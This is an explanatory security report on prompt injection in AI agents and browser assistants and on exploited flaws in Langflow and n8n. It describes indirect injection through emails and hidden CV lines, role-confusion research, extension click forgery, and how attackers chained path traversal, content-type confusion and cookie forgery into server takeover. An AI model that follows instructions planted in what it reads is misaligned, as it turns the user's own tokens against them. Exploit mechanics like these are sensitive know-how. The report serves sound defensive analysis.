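# Prompt Injection and Token-Handling Weaknesses in AI Agent Frameworks and Browser Extensions

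## Agents, browser extensions, tokens and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it call tools, such as a shell, a browser or a mail account, to finish a task. Developers usually build and run agents with software called an agent framework, which is often a server with a web interface. Examples include Langflow, n8n, OpenClaw and Semantic Kernel. A browser assistant is a similar system, an AI model that comes with a browser or browser extension and can read pages and act in them.

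All of this software holds credentials for other systems, because an agent can do little without logging in to them. An attacker can therefore target either the text that steers the model or the software that stores the credentials. Prompt injection is the first kind of attack, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. Most attacks on the surrounding software are older than language models and will be familiar to web developers.

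### An agent summarises an inbox

Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's Gmail. The user has already connected the account. As Google describes the procedure, the application sends the user to a Google page, where the user logs in and agrees to a list of permissions. Google's authorization server then issues the application an access token. A token is a string that grants access to whoever presents it, unless the issuer has bound it to a particular holder. The framework stores the token, and the task runs like this:

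1. The framework assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool, and passes it to the model.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, one that fetches messages) and fills in its settings. The model contacts no server itself.
3. The framework turns the call into a request to the Gmail API, the interface through which programs use Gmail, and puts the access token in the request's authorization header.
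4. Gmail's server checks that the token is valid and covers this operation, and returns the messages.
5. The framework adds the text of the messages to the prompt and runs the model again. The model writes the summary, or calls another tool.

None of these steps requires the token to pass through the model's text. Gmail's server checks the token but cannot check whose idea the request was.

The token's scope, the list of actions it permits, determines what the agent may do in the mailbox. Google offers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending mail on the user's behalf, a third for reading, composing and sending, and a fourth that adds permanent deletion. Summarising needs only the first, and Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works. But in *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on n8n's user forum, users report that the framework's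 built-in Gmail credential also asks for permission to modify and compose mail, and that sign-in fails if the user declines. They worked around this by setting up a custom credential. One forum thread is weak evidence about n8n as a whole, but it shows how an agent that only reads mail can hold a token that also permits sending.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When the framework adds the emails to the prompt, it puts strangers' writing next to the user's request. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes the model's input as a single sequence of text fragments. (Researchers also call these fragments tokens, but they are unrelated to access tokens.) The framework can distinguish the user's text from a web page's, but it can normally pass that distinction to the model only as more text. Special markers separate one turn of the conversation from the next, and an attacker cannot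 forge them because the software that splits up the text keeps them out of message contents. Within a turn, though, everything is ordinary text, and a genuine system note looks no different from one that an attacker wrote into a web page.

Frameworks routinely produce this mixture. Many build prompts from templates, in which the developer writes fixed text and leaves gaps for values that arrive later, such as a retrieved document. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) gives Semantic Kernel's support for the Handlebars template language as an example, and notes that the boundary between instruction and data in such a prompt is purely textual.

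Model developers label each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give the roles different authority. The model should use tool output as information and never follow it as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the label.

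Ye and colleagues then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probes gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The probes' results therefore depended on the style of the writing, and the labels made almost no difference. They found the same pattern in other models and with other roles, including user-style text under a tool label, as when an agent reads an email containing a command.

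A parser cannot fix prompt injection as it can SQL injection, the usual comparison. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which settle the structure of the command first so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and the buffer overflows of the 1990s, but explains that the same remedy does not carry over because natural language lacks the grammar that lets a parser tell code from data in SQL, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

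In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks that comparing the two does harm because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He doubts that there will ever be one. A model only predicts the next fragment of text, and methods that teach it to rank instructions above data add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

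*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into one shared representation and have nothing that enforces a separation. The proof does not rule out defences that stop most attacks, and designers can try to add a mechanism that enforces the separation. Penman's own method attempts this with small trained components that change the model's internal state at positions the framework marks as untrusted. Because the framework sets the marks, no text in the prompt can add or remove them. The method blocks most attacks written without knowledge of it, but an attacker who has the model's weights can still get past it. *Adaptive Evaluation* takes the stricter view that only software outside the model can enforce the separation.

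### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious prompt themselves, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal or ignore its operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the system will later read it.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the second idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. Until then, researchers had assumed that the user was the attacker. The paper lists several other routes for an attack: a web page or social media post that a search brings up, an email sent to a mailbox that an assistant reads, or a snippet that the user copies from a hostile site and pastes into a chat. The text can be invisible to a human reader. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and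 a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

The two kinds also have different victims. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security notes in *Generative AI Models* (2024) that an indirect injection can stop a model from carrying out the user's request as intended, as well as from following the operator's instructions. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

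An inbox is a very exposed data source because anyone who knows the address can write to it. If an email contains an attacker's instruction and the model follows it, the attacker chooses the agent's next tool call. Greshake and colleagues predicted this in 2023 for assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send replies. They added that such an email could spread like a worm, with each compromised assistant forwarding it.

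### The confused deputy

Gmail's server would carry out the attacker's request because the request passes every check the server applies. Security engineers call the agent in this position a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) is based on an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the output overwrite the billing records.

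Hardy considered the obvious remedies and rejected them. The compiler could hardly carry a list of every sensitive file, and users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, single objects that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. Users could then give the compiler access only to files they already had the right to change.

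An agent with a mailbox token is like the compiler, and the sender of an email is like the user who named the billing file. David C argues that the agent's case is worse because a language model is "inherently confusable", while programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on limiting the damage, measured as whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the summarising agent with the over-broad token, that includes sending mail in the user's name.

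### Extensions, messages and origins

Browser assistants add another channel. A browser extension is a small program that a user installs in the browser. Each Chrome extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the browser functions and websites the extension needs. Chrome limits the extension to what the manifest allows, so an attacker who takes over the extension gains only that access. Google therefore advises developers to keep the list short. That advice is hard to follow for an assistant meant to help on any page.

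An extension's code typically has two parts. The service worker runs in the background and can use the extension's privileges. Content scripts run inside web pages and can read and change their content. The Hacker Blog's *Kicking the Rims*, an older guide to auditing extensions, explains that a content script operates in the origin of its page but can also send messages to the extension's background code. A hostile page may be able to interfere with the content script, so Google's *Message passing* tells developers to assume that an attacker might have written any message from a content script, and to limit what such messages can trigger.

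Web pages and other extensions can also send messages to an extension directly. The developer lists the permitted senders in the manifest under the "externally_connectable" key. According to Google, if the developer omits the key, every other extension can connect but no web page can. An entry may cover all the subdomains of a site, in which case a flaw on any one of them gives an attacker an approved address to send from. According to Extension.js, a toolkit for extension developers, Firefox does not support the key, so web pages cannot message Firefox extensions this way.

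The receiving code should then perform an origin check, which compares the sender's origin, as the browser reports it, with the origin the developer expects. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web page, and browsers use it to decide which pages may share data. A shop's main site and its help subdomain have different origins, as do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page. For login messages that pass between browser windows, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires the two origins to match character for character.

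Even an exact origin match confirms only the address a message came from, not that the site's own code produced it or that a person wanted the action. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported research by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a user's click before running one of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another extension could forge one. An origin check alone does little to prevent this, because the other extension's content script can run inside the approved page.

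### How tokens work and how they end

The tokens in the inbox example follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets users grant one program limited access to their account with another. According to Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, it solved the problems caused by users giving outside applications their passwords. Each application had full access to the account, and users could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too.

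An access token is a string that replaces the password and grants only a particular scope of access for a limited time. Google's access tokens expire after an hour, according to the developer's guide *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*. Until an ordinary token expires, a thief can use it just as the agent can. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend binding tokens to their holder, so that the sender must also prove that they know a secret.

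A refresh token is a longer-lived token that a program uses to obtain new access tokens, so an agent can keep reading mail for months after the user consents once. The program sends it only to the authorization server, not to the mail server. Google's refresh tokens can last until the user revokes them, with exceptions such as a seven-day limit for most applications still in testing. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because each one represents all the access the user granted to that application.

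Rotation means issuing a new credential to replace an old one. Under OAuth's refresh-token rotation, the server invalidates the previous refresh token whenever it issues a new one. Rotating other credentials does not always invalidate the old one. For example, the owner of an API key can create a second key and switch every program to it while the first key still works.

Revocation means making a credential stop working. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a request that a program can send to tell the authorization server it no longer needs a token. The server then invalidates that token and, "if applicable", others that came from the same grant. Anyone responding to a theft therefore has to check which other tokens the server invalidates.

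### Four ways in

Attackers reach agents by four main routes. The first is an open server, meaning an agent framework that answers requests from the internet without requiring a login. The second is a file upload that the framework stores or processes unsafely. The third is injected text, which works through the model, and the fourth is a forged browser message, which works through the extension around the model. Either of the first two can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's computer over a network. Flaws of this sort usually receive a CVE, the public identifier of a known software flaw, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS.

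Whichever route the attacker takes, the tokens stored on the first compromised system are often more valuable than the system itself. A framework's server may hold tokens for mail, code repositories and cloud accounts, which let the attacker enter those systems without finding a flaw in any of them.

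## Agent servers left open to the internet

Most agent frameworks start out on a developer's own computer, and their default settings suit that. A program on a laptop can listen on the loopback address, which only software on the same machine can reach, so a password seems like a nuisance. If someone moves the program to a public address and keeps the defaults, every visitor gets the developer's access.

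### From a laptop to a public address

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people mostly use through messaging apps. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, describes it as a personal agent running on the user's device. Its gateway, the server process that other programs connect to, is meant to accept connections only from that device. *ASTELD* gives three reasons why so many gateways are reachable from the internet anyway: Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting, and deliberate choice. Docker runs a program in a container, a package with everything the program needs. When a user publishes a container's port, Docker by default opens it on all of the machine's network addresses, including any public ones, so it is easy to expose the gateway without noticing.

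Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted by The Stack (2026), attributes the exposure to how teams tried out ideas throughout 2025. They set up Langflow, n8n and similar tools and put them on public addresses to demonstrate prototypes, and nobody had the job of patching them afterwards. Some people who run Langflow may also expose it deliberately. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026), in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, point out that Langflow can offer the public a page for trying out a project without installing anything or obtaining a key.

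Langflow is a web-based editor in which users build an agent by connecting boxes in a diagram called a flow. A box can contain Python code, which the server runs. The security firm TrendAI notes that platforms like this deliberately expose code execution because they exist to run users' logic. An intruder who reaches this built-in feature can therefore use it to run commands on the server.

A Langflow server typically holds keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, as well as database logins, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the security firm Sysdig. Many of these credentials are stored in environment variables, settings that any code in the same process can read.

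### Automatic login

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* reviewed Langflow's source code and found no fault in the login logic or in the signed session tokens the server issues.

Automatic login bypasses that system. When the setting is on, anyone can request a session from a particular address on the server and receive a valid session token without a password. This saves some typing on a laptop, but on a public server it gives strangers access to every function that Langflow restricts to logged-in users. ThaiCERT's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Langflow AI Development Platform Actively Exploited*, an alert from Thailand's national computer emergency team, warns that the default configuration often has the setting on.

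Attackers know about this setting. TrendAI ran Langflow honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, and its analysts noted that one gave a token to an anonymous caller seconds before the attack. The exported recording lacks the server's reply, so this detail rests on the analysts' notes. Operators can switch the setting off. Sysdig also advises them to keep Langflow behind a firewall or a proxy that requires its own login.

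### A code checker that ran the code

Langflow users can write their own Python components, and the server has an endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) that checks whether this code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint did not require a login. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8.

Langflow's syntax checker required no login, which was dangerous because the checker executed the function definitions it found as well as reading the code. Python runs certain parts of a function when the function is defined, before anything calls it, so an attacker could put commands in those parts and the server would run them during the check. This allowed remote code execution by anyone who could reach the server.

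Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-3248 by requiring a login. The code-execution step behind that login has its own identifier, CVE-2026-0770. Where automatic login was on, an anonymous caller could get a session and then reach the same code. TrendAI could not tell from a recorded request which of the two flaws an attacker was using, or whether it was a third on the same endpoint, because that depended on the target's version and whether the caller held a session. A checker that parsed the code without executing it would have removed the underlying problem.

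The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-3248 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 5 May 2025. The catalogue lists flaws that CISA has evidence of attackers using and gives federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each. CISA added CVE-2026-0770 on 21 July 2026, five months after VulnCheck, where Reiter and colleagues work, added it to its own list of exploited flaws.

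Attacks on the endpoint continued long after the fix. Between May 2025 and July 2026, TrendAI's honeypots received 1,180 attempts from 70 addresses, and attackers took over a decoy three times. Reiter and colleagues watched an intruder use CVE-2025-3248 to enter one of their own decoys in April 2026, a year after VulnCheck first listed the vulnerability as exploited. Over the next two months, the intruder installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, switched off the machine's audit log and began scanning for other targets.

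### A public flow that visitors could replace

CVE-2026-33017 is a similar flaw in the Langflow endpoint that builds public flows, but requiring a login could not fix it. Langflow lets owners make their flows public so that people without an account can use them, which means the endpoint has to accept anonymous requests.

According to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the mistake was an optional request field that let a caller supply a complete flow definition, which the server would build instead of the one the owner had stored. Flow definitions contain Python code, and the server ran it without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what code can touch), so anyone allowed to use a flow could run any code on the machine. Anonymous visitors should be able to choose among stored public flows but not supply their own. Langflow's developers fixed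 the flaw in version 1.9.0, and Sysdig told anyone who could not yet upgrade to block the endpoint or disable public flows.

### Twenty hours from disclosure to attack

Langflow's advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, according to the copy in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026). Sysdig deployed Langflow honeypots with several cloud providers within hours. The first attack on them came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after publication.

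The early requests came from four addresses and were nearly identical. Each made the server run one harmless command and report the result to an outside address, which is how a scanner confirms a target is vulnerable. Sysdig identified the tool as nuclei, a widely used scanner, and thought a single operator was probably behind all four addresses. Attackers with their own scripts followed, and by about 25 hours after the advisory, one of them was copying the environment variables. That attacker then searched the disk for databases and files of application secrets.

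Sysdig could find no exploit code that was public at the time, but the advisory named the endpoint and explained the mechanism in enough detail for attackers to write their own.

Twenty hours is an upper limit on the time to the first attack, because someone could have attacked another server before anyone touched Sysdig's. Sysdig measured it on decoy servers, using traffic from six source addresses over two days, so the figure shows how quickly the first attackers acted but not how many victims there were. Sysdig's report also recommends software that detects attacks in progress, which the company sells. But the time stamps are specific, and CISA confirmed exploitation soon afterwards.

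The flaw's NVD entry appeared on 20 March, more than a day after the first attack. CISA listed the flaw on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April, three weeks after the attacks began. According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, which would leave a typical server open for nearly all of those three weeks.

Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project covering more than 83,000 CVEs, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Those figures measure the time to the first attack on a flaw anywhere, and the wait can be longer for any one server. Reiter and colleagues put a decoy with automatic login online on 12 May 2026, and eight days later an intruder had a working command line on it through a flaw in file uploads (CVE-2026-5027).

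### One user running another's flow

CVE-2026-55255 let any logged-in Langflow user run another user's flow, with the owner's credentials, if they knew the flow's identifier. Langflow lets other programs call a flow as if it were a language model, using either a readable name or a long random identifier. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, explains that the server checked ownership only when the caller used the name. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the server used one user's authority to carry out another user's request.

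The identifiers are too random to guess, but on 25 June 2026 Clark's team at Sysdig watched an attacker get them by requesting the list of flows from a Langflow server. Twenty seconds later, the attacker used them to ask a flow for its API keys. Clark regards the list as part of the flaw, because an attacker without identifiers can't exploit the missing check. Version 1.9.1 fixed the missing check, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026).

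The same attacker made only two such requests and put far more effort into CVE-2026-33017, returning to it about four times that day in failed attempts to install malware. Clark scores the ownership flaw at 9.9 and CVE-2026-33017 at 9.3, but thinks the attacker's preference was rational. On a server with one owner, someone who can run code already has everything the ownership flaw could provide. But on a hosted service where many customers share one Langflow installation and the provider isolates each customer's code, running code gets an attacker only into their own sandbox, while the ownership flaw opens a way into another customer's flows. Exploiting that flaw is also harder to notice, because the request looks like normal use.

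The scores are unsettled. Reiter and colleagues give the ownership flaw 8.4. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) gives the same score in its timeline of the flaw, which dates the GitHub advisory to 19 June, six days before the attack. CISA listed the flaw on 7 July and gave agencies three days to act.

Upgrading to 1.9.1 fixed these flaws but left public Langflow servers exposed to another, CVE-2026-9198, which affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. CISA listed it in early August. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker without a login could combine several Langflow functions to run code. Reiter and colleagues count twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of them first reported as exploited in 2026. Only six are in CISA's catalogue, so an operator who patches from that list alone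 would miss the other six.

### Who the attackers are

The only attribution to a named state group concerns a different flaw, CVE-2025-34291. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to a March 2026 analysis by Ctrl-Alt-Intel, the Iranian state-sponsored group MuddyWater used this flaw to get into target networks. The attribution rests on that one firm's analysis and does not extend to CVE-2026-33017, which became public the same month. Neither Sysdig report names a group behind the attacks on CVE-2026-33017.

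Most of the recorded activity looks like ordinary crime. Clark describes a financially motivated operator whose fixed script retried a dead download link about five times, apparently without anyone noticing. TrendAI lists four kinds of malware that attackers have delivered through Langflow: the Flodrix botnet, the JADEPUFFER ransomware campaign, and two Monero miners. Reiter and colleagues followed two intruders, one seeking credentials and the other computing power.

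### What the exposure counts measure

The Stack reported in June 2026 that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found about 7,000 reachable Langflow servers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the number Censys detected had grown by 169% in nine months. The main source for AI software as a whole is Censys's annual report, which journalists covered in October. The table also includes figures from *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

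| What was counted | Number | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable Langflow servers | about 7,000 | June 2026 | The Stack, from Censys |
| Langflow servers still vulnerable | "hundreds" | about August 2026 | Reiter and colleagues |
| OpenClaw instances | over 500,000 | late March 2026 | *ASTELD*, from other reports |
| OpenClaw control panels | 85,478 | 7 April 2026 | Pogorelec, from Censys |
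| OpenClaw control panels | over 54,000 | October 2026 report | Sabin, from Censys |
| n8n servers | 113,926 | July 2026 | Pogorelec, from Censys |
| Addresses running any of 44 AI products | 267,915 | July 2026 | Pogorelec, from Censys |

A scanner sends connection requests to public addresses and records the replies. It recognises a product from features such as the title of its web page or the port it uses, which for Langflow is normally 7860. Some products also report their version. Langflow does this without requiring a login, and TrendAI saw attackers request its version before choosing what to do next.

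The scanner can therefore establish that a product is running at an address and sometimes which version it is. Sabin says the Censys findings do not establish whether the deployments are open to attack. An operator may have turned on the login or disabled the faulty feature without changing the version number. Pogorelec reports that, among n8n servers whose version is visible, 76.1% run one affected by at least one flaw scored 9.0 or higher. Sabin puts that at roughly 77,000 servers, which is an estimate of how many need checking. Even the warning described in *CRITICAL* (2021), which the non-profit scanner Shadowserver sends to network owners, covers machines that "may have a vulnerability".

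You can't tell from a server's version number whether anyone has broken into it. Clark writes of about 7,000 servers "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017. That number matches the Censys count of reachable Langflow servers, and if it came from there, it is a count of possible targets. Some of the servers in such counts may also be decoys, since several firms run Langflow servers for attackers to find.

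Estimates of OpenClaw's exposure depend heavily on what a scanner counts. *ASTELD*'s half a million is about six times the number of control panels that Censys found within about two weeks. *ASTELD* takes its count of "instances" from other reports, while Censys counts a specific web page that its own scanner received, so Censys has the safer figure for exposed panels. *ASTELD* puts the number that attackers could directly take over at about 15,000, or 3% of its total. The number of exposed panels has clearly grown since Censys found two of them six days after OpenClaw's first release with a control panel, on 5 January 2026.

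Censys's totals also differ between publications. Cybersecurity Dive, citing a preview of the annual report, gave 183,000 addresses running AI services in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026. The final report gives 164,088 for that October and 267,915 for July. Both versions show growth of a little over 60%, so the growth rate is more reliable than the totals.

Scans also miss servers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that some people run the agent behind Cloudflare, a service that stands between a website and its visitors, and that nobody has published a reliable count of them. Sherlock adds that developers start and stop these servers as needed, so a company that scans its own network on a fixed day can easily find none.

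## File uploads that give control of an agent server

Agent products accept files freely because their usefulness depends on the documents they can read. People often use Langflow and n8n to build a knowledge base, a store of company documents that a model can consult. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff need an easy way to add documents, so the builder gives them an upload form. Other forms are open to the public. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) gives the examples of job applicants sending CVs to a screening workflow and customers attaching screenshots to a support request. Chat windows often accept attachments too.

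The code that handles an upload has to control where the server writes the file and make sure that the file the server later reads is the one the visitor sent. Langflow's developers made a mistake in the code that writes files, and n8n's developers made one in the code that reads them. Either mistake could let a stranger take over the server. These attacks hardly depend on the file's contents, although a correctly stored file can still carry a prompt injection.

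### A file name that leads out of its folder

When a browser uploads a file, it sends the file's name along with its contents. Anyone who writes their own request can set that name to any text. Operating systems treat `..` in a path as "the folder above this one". If a server adds the name unchanged to the path of its upload folder, a name containing `..` can lead to another part of the disk, which is called path traversal.

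The security firm Tenable found the flaw CVE-2026-5027 in the Langflow endpoint that receives uploaded files. The endpoint did not check the file name, so an attacker could write a file anywhere the Langflow process had permission to write.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33309* (2026) describes what seems to be the same problem as CVE-2026-5027. Another researcher found the problem while reviewing Langflow's recent patch for a similar flaw. The developers had put their check in the code that handles web requests, where it covered file names in the request's address. An uploaded file's name arrives in the form data, so it bypassed the check, and the underlying storage code accepted any path.

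A check in the storage code would have covered both cases. Before writing a file, the code can work out its full path and refuse the write if that path falls outside the permitted folder. Developers can also discard the visitor's file name and generate a random one.

### From a misplaced file to running code

To run commands, the attacker has to put the file where another program will execute it. According to Orca Security, the attacker could do this by adding a job to the server's task scheduler or overwriting a configuration file.

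IBM's *Path Traversal in APIRequest Component via Content-Disposition Header*, a bulletin on a related Langflow flaw, describes a third way to gain control of the server. Whenever Python starts, it checks its package folder for certain files, some of which can contain code. Langflow's official Docker image lets the server process write to that folder, so code planted there runs the next time the container restarts.

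In the flaw described in IBM's bulletin, CVE-2026-8859, a Langflow component that fetches data from the web could save the response to disk under whatever file name the remote server supplied. An attacker can exploit this without anyone uploading a file, so an agent's downloads need the same check as its uploads.

### From Tenable's first report to the attacks

Tenable tried to contact Langflow's maintainers three times in January and February 2026, according to The Hacker News, and disclosed the flaw publicly on 27 March. The maintainers released a fix 19 days later, on 15 April.

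On 9 June, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck announced that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The Stack quotes Condon as saying that the attackers had written "what appear to be test files" to VulnCheck's decoy servers. An attacker who can write a harmless file to a server knows that it is vulnerable and can come back later.

At least one intruder had already got into the automatic-login decoy that Reiter and colleagues ran in May and installed a remote-access program and a script for collecting credentials. On 29 May the intruder added an hourly scheduled task to keep their access. The next day the script ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to an outside address. When VulnCheck examined the machine on 8 June, it had an open connection to a chat server that the intruder used to send it commands.

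Condon's description of the writes as tests was therefore incomplete even at the time. Both accounts are based on decoys, so the number of real victims is unknown.

### Which version fixed the flaw

Langflow 1.9.0 fixed CVE-2026-5027. Tenable and GitLab both give that version, and the maintainer confirmed it to Tenable.

Sources disagree for several reasons. The Hacker News (2026) initially reported the flaw as unpatched, then corrected the article after hearing from Tenable. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, records the affected version only as "0" and names no fixed release. Some advisories cite 0.8.3, but Hexnode explains that this number belongs to langflow-base, a component package with its own numbering. Orca Security recommends 1.10.0, the newest release at the time, and gives 1.9.0 as the minimum.

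The Stack also reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge the flaw and release a fix. Based on the release date, the fix came about three months after Tenable's first report, though public confirmation did not come until June.

### Why an 8.8 can become a 9.8

CVE-2026-5027 has a published severity score of 8.8. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) reproduces the vector, a string of codes that records the assumptions behind the score, including that the attacker needs an ordinary user account. But on a Langflow server with automatic login, anyone can get a session without an account.

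The effect on the score is easy to work out. Version 3.1 of CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability and rounds the total up to one decimal place. The vector for this flaw assumes the worst outcome for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which gives:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Exploitability depends on four things:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × P

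The first 0.85 means the attack works over a network, 0.77 means it is not complex, and the second 0.85 means no one but the attacker has to do anything. P depends on the account the attacker needs.

| Account needed | P | Exploitability | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| None | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 |

With automatic login on, CVE-2026-5027 scores 9.8, the same as the code-checker flaw CVE-2025-3248. CVSS labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical". An organisation that patches critical flaws first and relies on the lower published score would patch CVE-2026-5027 later, even if its own server has automatic login on.

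GitLab scores the flaw at 9.9. It also assumes the attacker has an ordinary account, but it counts damage that spreads beyond Langflow to the rest of the machine. Counting that damage and assuming the attacker needs no account gives 10.0.

### How n8n read files that nobody had uploaded

An n8n user builds a workflow by connecting steps called nodes. Many workflows start with a webhook, an address that triggers the workflow when it receives a request. Forms and chat windows start workflows this way.

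A request that carries data normally has a content type, a label for the format of the data. The sender writes this label, so it can be false. Attias, a researcher at the security firm Cyera, found that a false label could make n8n hand over files from its own disk. The flaw is CVE-2026-21858, which Cyera named Ni8mare, and the attack on the form code has four steps:

1. n8n uses the declared content type to choose a parser. For a file upload, the upload parser saves each file at a random location in a temporary folder and adds the location to a list attached to the request. For any other type, a general parser turns the whole request body into data fields.
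2. n8n then runs the code for the node that received the request. The code for chat attachments first confirms that the sender declared a file upload, but the code for forms skipped this check.
3. The attacker submits a form and declares some other type, so the general parser runs. It copies the attacker's own fields into the request, and these can include a list of file locations, which only the server should write.
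4. The form code copies the file at each listed location into n8n's permanent storage, as it would after a real upload. If the attacker has named a file that was already on the server, the rest of the workflow receives that file.

This kind of error is called content-type confusion. n8n's upload parser uses a library that picks random locations for uploaded files so that visitors cannot control them, but an attacker could bypass this protection by making n8n use the other parser.

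n8n's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0. Adding the missing check to the form code is enough to stop this particular attack. A stronger design would keep the server's list of saved files somewhere that visitors' data can never reach, because then a developer who forgot the check in a future node would not reopen the hole.

According to OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026), n8n offered no official workaround. Operators who could not upgrade could only restrict or disable their public forms and webhooks.

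### Reading the stolen file through a chat window

After the fourth step, the attacker has made the server copy one of its own files but cannot see the contents unless some part of the workflow sends the file back.

Attias demonstrated this with a company knowledge base, where employees added documents through a form and asked questions about them in a chat window. The stolen file went into the knowledge base like any other document, so Attias could read it by asking about it in the chat. This required no prompt injection, because the model was answering an ordinary question from its documents.

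Attias loaded n8n's entire user database into the knowledge base and then asked the chat for the administrator's details instead of extracting them from the database file by hand.

n8n (2026) describes another way for the file to get out, a form that ends by returning a file to the visitor. Its notice tells operators that they are affected only if they have an active workflow with a form of this kind. That condition looks too narrow, since Attias got the files out through a chat. King (2026), in *The Ni8mare Test*, adds that the form does not even need an upload field.

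Langflow has had a similar flaw. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-19306* (2026), a logged-in attacker could name a file on the server when asking Langflow to run a flow. Langflow then added the file's text to the prompt and sent it to whichever model the flow used. If an outside company ran that model, the company received the text. The flaw affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.11.2, so an operator who upgraded only to 1.9.0 to fix the upload flaw still has this one.

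### Forging an administrator's session

When a user logs in, n8n gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to show who is logged in. n8n signs the cookie with a secret key that is different for every installation. The signature normally prevents forgery because only the server has the key.

Attias found that two files held everything needed to forge a login cookie. The cookie contains the user's ID and ten characters of a hash, a scrambled value computed from the user's email address and password data. On a typical self-hosted installation, the database file contains those details and a configuration file contains the signing key. Attias read both files through the knowledge base, computed a valid cookie for the administrator and logged in without learning the password.

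An administrator can create workflows in n8n, which has a node that runs commands on the server. Attias used this node to turn a flaw that only allowed file reads into remote code execution.

Upgrading n8n stops further thefts, but a stolen key still works. An operator who suspects that someone has copied these files also has to replace the key.

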